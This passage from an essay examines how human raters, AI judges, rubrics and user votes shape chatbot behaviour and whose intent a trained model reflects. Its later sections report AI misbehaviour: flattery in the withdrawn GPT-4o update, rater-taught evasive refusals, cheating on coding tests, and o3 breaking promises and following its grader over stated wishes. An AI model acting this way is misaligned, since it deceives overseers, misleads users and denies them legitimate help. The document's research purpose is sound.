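3. The researchers read off the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as its next piece of text, and rescale them to add up to 1.
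4. These rescaled probabilities are the label.

If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.10, the label is 75% for A. The reward model then learns to score A higher than B by ln 3, or about 1.10 points, just as it would from a hundred raters who split 75 to 25. The rest of training is the same as in RLHF.

In a second version, the judge reasoned in writing before it answered. Its labels then favored one response almost completely, and models trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting how much the judge's choice could count. They kept each label between 40% and 60%, so even when the judge was certain, the label taught a lead of at most 0.41 points for the preferred response.

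### The people left in Constitutional AI

The method removed people from only one part of the process.

| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons of harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Comparisons to test the finished models | About 18,400 | None |

People still made 43% of the comparisons that trained the reward model. Raters also had some influence on the version of the judge that reasoned in writing, because it used the helpful assistant, which had learned from them. The simpler version used a model that had only learned to predict text, so raters had not shaped its judgments. Raters likewise influence the judge when a developer uses a finished chatbot for that role.

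The researchers had to check that the judge could recognize harm before they relied on it. They tested models on 438 comparisons that Anthropic's own researchers had written and ranked, so a judge counted as accurate if it agreed with their rankings.

Crowdworkers then found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, but the instructions to workers had changed since those labels were collected. The workers who produced the labels had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". By the time of the test, the researchers considered evasiveness a fault, and they told the testers to prefer a response that explained its objections if both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this change probably lowered the scores of the older assistant, which had learned to be evasive from its raters under the earlier instructions. The comparison does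 show a practical advantage of principles, because a developer that changes its mind can rewrite a sentence instead of buying new labels.

AI feedback also produced a behavior that nobody seems to have wanted. When training went on too long, the assistant answered many provocative prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", even when the user asked whether white people are superior. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They had to read the model's answers to find out what their principles lacked, much as the participants in the criteria-drift study did.

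### What short principles leave to the judge

The main argument for a constitution is that people can read it. Sixteen principles fit on a page or two, but nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and explain what behavior they favor overall. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) presents this readable document as one of the main differences from RLHF. Readability is an advantage because critics can object to a sentence far more easily than to a dataset.

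However, the judge still has to interpret the sentence, as raters had to interpret labeling guidelines, and "wise" and "polite" are at least as vague as the words in those guidelines. In follow-up work, Anthropic tried reducing the constitution to a single principle, to do what is best for humanity. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) warns that such a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque AI model.

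In the original experiment, using more principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers. This suggests that the judge's own idea of harm may largely determine the results even with a longer list. But many of the 16 principles were nearly identical, so the extra ones may have added little.

### Recovering the principles behind ratings

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse the process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, starting with existing ratings and looking for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the raters' choices as possible. A developer can use this list to see what its raters have taught its model.

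1. A language model reads each comparison along with the rater's choice, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, at random.
4. A language model applies each principle separately to the comparisons, and marks which response it favors or that it isn't relevant.
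5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, along with those that are relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by how many more choices they get right than wrong.

The researchers first tried this on small datasets built around rules they had chosen, such as preferring lemon to raspberry ice cream, and the method often recovered rules very close to the originals. Real ratings are harder because different lists can fit them equally well. If longer responses are usually more thorough, "prefer longer" and "prefer more thorough" reproduce nearly the same choices. Findeis and colleagues therefore call their lists a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data. The 10% cutoff could also remove an important principle that seldom applies, such as one about how to answer someone in danger.

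A later test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons that four people had each judged, with the majority choice as the label. GPT-4o matched these labels about as well with the extracted principles as without any. That result can't show that the principles were the raters' reasons, because GPT-4o could have done just as well without using them.

In a second, more informative test, the researchers reversed every label. GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the reversed labels without principles and 61% with principles extracted from those labels, so the written principles mostly overrode its usual preferences. This effect depends on which model does the judging. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the principles GPT-4o had extracted. Developers rarely ask for anything so contrary to a model's preferences. When a principle differs only slightly from the judge's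 preferences, it is harder to tell which of them determined the label.

### Judging what experts dispute

Models might also replace expensive specialists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

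The human agreement figure applies only to selected pairs of proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with four researchers assigned to each. Baig and colleagues then compared each person's preferences with those of two others who had worked separately. They agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement with people outside the pair was 49%. It reached 68% only where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion. The benchmark keeps only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which raises agreement to 77%.

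These figures cast some doubt on whether discussion resolves disagreement. In the project on summaries, discussion produced 95% agreement among the people who had talked. In TASTE, however, discussion brought people no closer to agreeing with colleagues who hadn't taken part.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the experts therefore covers only the cases where experts agreed most. On most of the original pairs, experts had no shared opinion for a model to match. An AI judge used in training would still label those pairs, and its labels could look as firm as those for the clear cases, as with the contested chatbot responses described earlier.

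The models also made systematic mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on pairs answering the same question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs. Showing models examples of the experts' choices helped only some of them. Their explanations suggested that they often just looked for techniques that particular raters liked, without learning what makes a proposal good.

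A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. With more time they might have agreed more, and the gap between them and the models might have narrowed or widened.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric gives the judge a narrower job. Instead of asking which answer is better, the developer asks a specialist to list what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and a physician writes three criteria:

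| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services | +8 |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +3 |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −6 |

A grading model checks each criterion, and the answer's score is commonly its points divided by the highest possible total, here 11. An answer that only tells the user to call for help gets 8/11, or 73%. If it also suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes by morning, it gets 2/11, or 18%. In reinforcement learning, this score can replace the reward model's score.

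HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle conversations about health, shows how much human work a rubric project can involve. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and it contains 5,000 conversations (about 19 per physician) with physician-written rubrics. Scoring with the rubrics also revealed weaknesses that average scores had hidden, including unreliable behavior in emergencies and when a model should have asked for more information.

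HealthBench is a test, but when a developer trains on rubrics like these, the people who write them have more influence than ordinary raters. A rater's choice is one of thousands, and nobody knows the reason for it, whereas a rubric's writer puts the reason in writing, and it is applied to every answer the model tries for that prompt. In the chest pain example, the physician also made the penalty for suggesting a delay twice as large as the reward for asking about duration. Another physician might have set the penalty at 10, and no one will notice the difference unless the developer asks several specialists about the same prompt. The TASTE researchers and the screened experts in MultiPref both showed that experts can't be assumed to agree. The grading model also adds some interpretation, for instance when it decides whether "see how you feel tomorrow" counts as a suggestion to wait.

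Automatic checks remove the rater most completely. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one, and in programming it can run the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is then 1 or 0, and no person or model has to judge the work. People still choose the problems and write or approve the answers and tests, so a test that misses a bug will reward code that contains it. But when the answers and tests are right, the reward doesn't depend on a rater's background or mood.

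These automatic checks can't cover most of what raters have been disagreeing about. Two solutions with the same final answer earn the same reward even if only one is clear and polite. Baig and colleagues point out that efforts to automate research have mostly focused on fields with crisp measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering, while much of AI safety research has no such measures and relies on subjective human judgment. Judging advice about a difficult conversation or a summary of a political dispute also relies on subjective judgment. If developers use automatic checks wherever they can, a larger share of the questions left to paid raters and AI judges will have no agreed answer.

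### Users' votes and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users also rate answers, without pay, when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these votes directly to train an update to GPT-4o, which it released on April 24 and 25 and started to withdraw on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The sycophantic update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

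The company didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points below a frank one on the primary signal but 0.8 points above it on the votes. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer trails by 0.24 points. If that weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 points, though nobody's opinion of flattery has changed. Reinforcement learning can turn even a lead that small into a habit.

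User votes may not have been the only cause of the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that several changes may have contributed, though each had looked beneficial on its own. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

Still, a user's vote differs from a paid rater's comparison. The user usually sees one answer, has no guidelines, and may be judging how the answer felt. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described votes as a way to teach its models how to apply the principles in the Model Spec. But the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and presumably few users were voting on whether an answer complied with it.

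Votes then helped the update pass its final test, in which OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A model trained partly to win votes will tend to do well on such a test, even if it has other faults. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, although none of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy. The company released it anyway because users seemed to like it. It later called this "the wrong call" and wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was its own responsibility. A few people who knew what the company wanted had sensed a problem that the much larger number of votes didn't reveal, but their doubts were easy to overrule because they had only impressions to report.

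### Human ratings in current models

Project Lily and Anthropic's system cards show that paid rating continues alongside the newer methods, but neither Anthropic nor the company behind Project Lily discloses how much of it goes into training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences from earlier cards in the section on training.

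OpenAI's documents are no more specific. Its system card for GPT-5.6 lists information from users, "human trainers and researchers" among the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, adds that the company and its vendors create data for many kinds of tasks, some of it with experienced professionals. It doesn't specify whether these professionals write examples, compare answers or draft rubrics. The summary gives amounts only for whole categories such as text. For text, OpenAI ticked the top range, more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a billion tokens of ratings would be less than a ten-thousandth of the total.

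The amount of data would be a poor guide to raters' influence, since rankings for about 33,000 prompts were enough to change how GPT-3 behaved. A breakdown of how much of the training reward comes from people, AI judges and automatic checks would be more useful, but none of these documents includes one. Even a breakdown might count some AI judgments as human, because some raters secretly use chatbots.

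Raters may also influence later models without rating anything for them. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Human trainers had contributed to GPT-5.6, and any preferences it learned from them could pass to Astra through that data.

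## Whether the resulting intent belongs to the developer, the raters or neither

A rater's preference can reach a later model through text that an earlier model wrote, and by then nobody can trace it to a person. Whether the resulting intent belongs to the developer, the raters or nobody depends partly on the raters' intended role, which developers seldom state.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne calls the three possible roles extension, evidence and authority. They differ most clearly when a developer and its raters disagree. Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about a religious festival. The developer's researchers find the joke harmless, but most raters mark it as offensive.

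If the raters' role is to extend the developer's judgment, they are standing in for researchers who don't have time to look at every response. They should have answered as the researchers would, so their disagreement is a mistake and the researchers can overrule it. If their role is to supply evidence, their disagreement gives the researchers a reason to change their minds. If the raters have authority over the decision, the researchers should drop the joke even if they still think it harmless.

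Authority needs the most explaining, since signing up with a vendor doesn't give raters the right to decide for the public. Coyne sets two conditions. The raters must be a random or representative sample of the population, like a small legislature, and the developer must have agreed, at least implicitly, to abide by their decisions. He argues that a company can be bound by people it hired, since governments set up agencies to make decisions independently, or even to supervise the governments themselves.

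Each role calls for a different way of running the project. Evidence has two rows in the table because raters can give evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community thinks.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to merge them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Which response best fits company policy? | Against the developer's own labels, and by agreement among raters | Usually a single winner |
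| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement among raters | Usually a single winner |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | By neither of these methods | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | By neither of these methods | Whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

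A practice that suits one role for raters can work badly in another. High agreement is a good sign if the raters are looking for a correct answer, but if the aim is to record the views of a divided public, it probably means that the developer hired too narrow a group.

### Mixed roles and how they fail

Most real projects mix the roles. Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, because raters can't speak for the public if the developer picked them for agreeing with it, trained them on its examples and overruled them when they strayed. Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, since the rater then has two standards to meet. They don't conflict when the developer wants its model to follow an outside standard, such as medical accuracy, because it then extends its own judgment best by hiring people who know medicine.

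Evidence and authority are the easiest to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

He describes three ways in which a project can go wrong if it mixes roles carelessly:

- In self-defeat, one part of the project undoes another. A developer might hire raters to learn what a community finds offensive, then dismiss those who disagree with its researchers.
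- In fragmentation, the instructions don't make the role clear. One rater applies company policy, another follows their own conscience, a third guesses at public opinion, and the reward model learns from all of them as if they had answered the same question.
- In misattribution, the developer's public account of the process doesn't match what it did.

Misattribution matters because it can shift blame. A developer that says experts or a representative public made the decisions invites people to hold those raters partly responsible for the results. If the developer screened the raters for agreement and kept the power to overrule them, it shifts blame to them while keeping control, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". A developer can also give up some control without ever claiming to. This happened at Anthropic if, as the company said, it had not known about the list of approved and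 banned websites that its vendor Surge AI drew up.

Fragmentation, which Coyne suggests is partly responsible for the low agreement among raters, may explain less of it than he hopes. In OpenAI's earlier project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about as often as the raters did. The researchers had written the standards themselves, so they could hardly have been unsure whose to apply. Uncertainty about the rater's role therefore can't have added much disagreement there, though it may add more where raters judge politics or offense.

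### How well the labels fit OpenAI and Anthropic

Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension. He relies on the screening test and on the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, although they also named the raters and the customers in the same passage. The label fits less well with the stated aim of Ouyang and colleagues, who wanted a model that acts according to users' intentions.

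That makes InstructGPT closer to the exception, in which the developer wants to follow someone else's standard. OpenAI wanted the model to do what users wanted, and hired people to judge what that was. But on this reading, the researchers had no special authority to correct a rater about what a user meant by a two-line prompt, so screening candidates for agreement with the researchers made sense only if the researchers were better at guessing what users meant.

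As an example of fragmentation, Coyne cites the instruction to make sure that responses are helpful, truthful and harmless, which he thinks leaves raters unsure whose standards to use. It's a weak example, because the sentence comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, not those for the training data, and detailed explanations of all three words follow it. The rest of the page supports him better, because raters who followed it carefully had to change roles more than once. They applied company policy when they followed its order of priorities, and judged a matter of fact when they decided which response was more likely to harm an end user. In borderline cases, they used their own taste to decide which response they would rather receive.

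The Anthropic project counts as evidence in this scheme, because Bai and colleagues left the meaning of the key words largely to the raters. Coyne notes that the Slack channel for hard cases diluted the raters' judgment with the researchers' own. A more basic problem is that the raters' preferences may not have been evidence of anything. The researchers mainly wanted to test their training techniques, and almost any reasonably consistent set of preferences would have been enough for that. They also called their agreement with the raters poor, whereas researchers who regarded the raters as witnesses might have asked which side was wrong.

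One result does favor the evidence reading. The largest reward model had learned only from raters' choices, but it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This could happen if each choice combined a widely shared sense of quality with some personal error, and training removed part of the error. The sample and the difference were small, but the result suggests that merging raters' choices can produce a model closer to the developer's view than the raters are.

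Few projects treat raters as having authority. Coyne counts jury learning among them, but the developer still picks the jury, so the raters have only as much authority as the developer gives them.

The question remains when an AI judge replaces the raters. In his account, the intent behind Constitutional AI is also a mixture. The written principles extend the developer's judgment, while the judge adds what it learned from its training text about how people use words like "harmful".

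### "Alignment" as an empty signifier

Developers can leave the raters' role vague partly because "alignment", the word for their goal, is vague. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) calls the word an "empty signifier", a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier has no fixed meaning, so many groups can support it because each gives it its own meaning. Hardly anyone objects to an AI that is "aligned with human values", including people who want opposite things from it.

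The vagueness has to end when labeling starts, because someone must decide which qualities to ask about and what those words mean when comparing two actual responses. The choice of values then depends on who makes these decisions. Kirk and colleagues sort projects by whether they name specific qualities or just ask which response is better, and by whether they define their terms in detail or leave the definitions to the raters. They put Anthropic's project among those that name the qualities but leave the meaning open, which roughly matches the evidence label. In the extreme case, a study left both decisions to its respondents by asking how far an edited response improved on the original "in terms of alignment with human values".

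The criticism is fair when applied to slogans, but "alignment" does exclude some things, such as a chatbot that insults every user and invents every fact. Kirk and colleagues ask dataset builders to state whether they regard disagreement as information or as noise. Doing so would reveal some of the mixtures described above, but it wouldn't settle whose intent a model has, because even a project with detailed definitions relies on raters for cases the definitions don't cover.

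### The case for the developer

The developer controls every stage, from hiring the raters and throwing out ratings it dislikes to testing the model and deciding whether to release it. Similarly, a film director keeps the takes that work without planning every gesture an actor makes, and people reasonably call the result the director's film.

Coyne gives two further reasons to treat raters as an extension of the developer, at least for some purposes. First, a company has an interest in its reputation, and perhaps in its own freedom of speech, which gives it a claim to decide matters such as tone. Second, if the raters' judgments count as the company's own, someone is still accountable when the model does harm.

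The developer is unlike a film director, who watches the takes. At five minutes per prompt, one researcher would have needed about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work, to review all the rankings that trained InstructGPT's reward model. On most of those prompts, OpenAI had no view for a rater to extend.

There may be no single answer that "the developer" would have given about a case it hadn't discussed. A company is many people, and even the researchers on the summaries project often disagreed about comparisons they hadn't discussed. This is an objection to the defender's reply that the developer's intent is whatever it would have said if asked.

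The case is much stronger for responsibility than for authorship. A newspaper can be liable for a column its editors barely read, but that doesn't make them the column's authors.

### The case for the raters

The reward model learns from the guidelines only through raters' choices, so an instruction affects the model only as far as raters follow it. The reward model was trained on the choices of raters who ignored Anthropic's warning about invented web addresses, but not on the warning itself. In cases the guidelines don't cover, it has only the raters' choices to learn from.

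Developers often tell raters to set their own views aside, which counts against treating the resulting intent as the raters' own. OpenAI asked its raters to work out what the user wanted, and xAI told its tutors which political attitudes to look out for. Similarly, a court interpreter chooses every word the jury hears, but the testimony belongs to the witness. This comparison fails when the guidelines don't cover a case and the prompt is ambiguous, because the rater then has no clear intent to convey and has to decide. Even then, the choice may not express a settled opinion, since some raters contradict themselves when they see the same item again.

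What raters choose also differs from what the model learns. Someone who prefers a 300-word answer about necklaces to a 50-word one has compared two answers, without deciding that a chatbot should write at length to millions of people. Coyne points out the difference between asking whether a response is offensive and asking whether a system should be able to produce it. Only the second question invites raters to decide how the model should behave. The instructions that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 mostly asked for judgments of particular responses.

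"Co-author" accurately describes where much of the content came from, but it implies more awareness than raters have. Each rater is like someone who writes a few sentences of a book without seeing the rest or knowing how the editor will join the pieces.

### The case for neither

Perhaps nobody intends the model's overall behavior if nobody can see all of it. As in the A, B, C example, a reward model can learn a ranking that no rater holds. The same can happen with a trait, such as InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin. Technical settings such as the penalty weight β also affect which slight preferences become habits, although they aren't judgments about what makes a good answer.

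Institutions, however, regularly adopt results that no member preferred. A parliament can pass a budget that none of its members would have written, and people still speak of what parliament intended. A group may therefore have an intention even if no individual in it held that view.

But members of parliament can read the budget, and they vote on the final text. Nobody votes on a reward model's ranking, and nobody could read it, since it covers every response the AI might give. The closest thing to a final vote is the developer's decision to release the AI after testing it. That decision can reasonably make the behavior the developer tested and approved its own, even if the behavior originated elsewhere. It is a weaker reason to attribute behavior the tests missed to the developer. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update is good evidence that it had not intended the flattery.

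On this view, a trait that nobody intended can later become the developer's intent if the company discovers it, understands it and decides to keep it. But tolerating a known fault doesn't make it intended. Drug companies, for example, sell medicines with side effects that they would remove if they could.

### A question about marriage

The three answers lead to different conclusions about an exchange in which Bai and colleagues asked their model whether two men should be allowed to marry. The model replied that it had no personal opinions. It then said that all US states allow same-sex marriage, so the answer under US law was yes, and that 60% of Americans supported it. The researchers remarked that the focus on the United States might be a problem and thought it probably came from training the model in English with US-based raters.

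| Whose intent counts | Is the focus on the US a mistake? | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | Probably, since its researchers had doubts about it | New guidelines or a different training mix |
| The raters' | Perhaps not, since Americans talking to one another would assume US law | Raters from more countries |
| Nobody's | There is no earlier intention to measure it against | Someone would have to decide for the first time |

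The reply also disclaims any opinion and then says yes. Bai and colleagues found that changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in training could produce a model that avoided sensitive subjects or one that almost always engaged with them. The half-refusal may have come from this balance and not from anyone's opinion about how to discuss marriage, but the researchers didn't trace the cause of this particular reply.

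Coyne recommends separate processes for separate qualities rather than giving all such decisions to the same people. He would use extension for style, evidence for factual accuracy, evidence about community views for offensiveness, and authority for political controversy. His example of political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but argues that refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

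This is his most debatable recommendation, because a representative panel could vote for silence about a plain fact. For the marriage question, the developer would also have to choose which population the panel should represent. American and Ugandan panels would probably give very different instructions, and the same chatbot may serve both countries. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but warned that such models might still affect people outside those groups. Separate processes also leave open how to weigh one quality against another. Coyne concedes this, but replies that one can also ask which of the three roles should make that decision.

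### What an AI would learn as "designer intent"

Even a very capable AI might not be able to solve these problems by working out what its designers meant and filling the gaps itself. It could find at least three different things: the aim the developer states, the habits of the raters, and the rule that produces the score.

A test item from Bai and colleagues shows how a reward model can depart from the developer's intent. A user asks for help understanding US presidential elections. One response admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other gives a fluent explanation that it attributes to a government website, but it puts the total number of electors at 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. The first response better fits Anthropic's stated aim of honesty, but the reward model scored the second much higher. The researchers don't report asking the raters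 about this pair, but the raters rarely checked facts, so many might have preferred the second as well. The researchers wrote both responses themselves, and the reward model had been trained only on text from models, which may be why it did so badly.

An AI that fully understood the situation would know all this, but that knowledge alone would not determine which of the three it acted on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested which one training favors. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards.

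They couldn't just state the grader's preference in a prompt, because a capable model may recognize a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. Instead, they changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers write documents in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
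2. They train one copy of the model on about 9,200 of these documents.
3. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks. If the copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows which party the model follows.

The documents need to describe an opposing party's preference as well. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that the others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

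Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They first tested trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the earliest version to the latest, whether the grader was set against users, the leadership or an invented EU law. The balance among the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone.

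The next test was of honesty. The model could finish a coding task only by promising a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool and then using it. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
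| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The 9% result matters as much as the 87% because the documents in that condition said that the leadership wanted the task finished, so the late version went against the developer's supposed wishes when it kept its promise. It followed the grader both when it was honest and when it was dishonest.

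In one run, the late version's written reasoning included the leadership's view that breaking a commitment is a failure even if the task gets done, followed by the point that the grader ran tests and would fail an unfinished task. The model then made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked this transcript because it was striking, so it isn't evidence of how often such reasoning occurs, but it shows that a model can represent the developer's stated aim correctly and still act on the scoring rule.

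The experiment was limited to one training run of one model, and the beliefs were artificial. The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model. The method detected a large change in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. On one coding choice, that model's average shift toward the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

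More importantly, the grader in the documents was an automatic one for code, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot trained on human ratings pursues the ratings instead of what they are meant to measure. If one did, it would be writing for its raters as the reward model represents them, which might mean writing for people who don't click on links.

Ordinary training can't easily remove this tendency, because a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, therefore recommends checking for reward-seeking during training and not only after release.

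### Central cases and margins

One could reply that intent can be clear in most cases and unsettled only at the edges. People argue over whether a man with thinning hair is bald without doubting that some men are. Presumably the developer and the raters would all prefer an answer that names South Africa's actual president, and the reward model would score it higher, so it hardly matters there whose preference the model learned. Some of the evidence supports this reply. For instance, people using Cisco's long definitions seldom disagreed about hate speech.

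Disagreement about nonviolent crime was much more common, though, so there can be many borderline cases. People also don't always agree on which cases are clear. Many on both sides of the marriage question would say the answer is obvious.

Within those limits, the reply is a good answer to the claim that a trained model reflects no one's intent, but it doesn't address what Højmark and colleagues found. Keeping an explicit promise is a central case of honesty, and the documents stated the leadership's wishes plainly. Yet when the same documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the late version of o3 broke its promise in 87% of runs.
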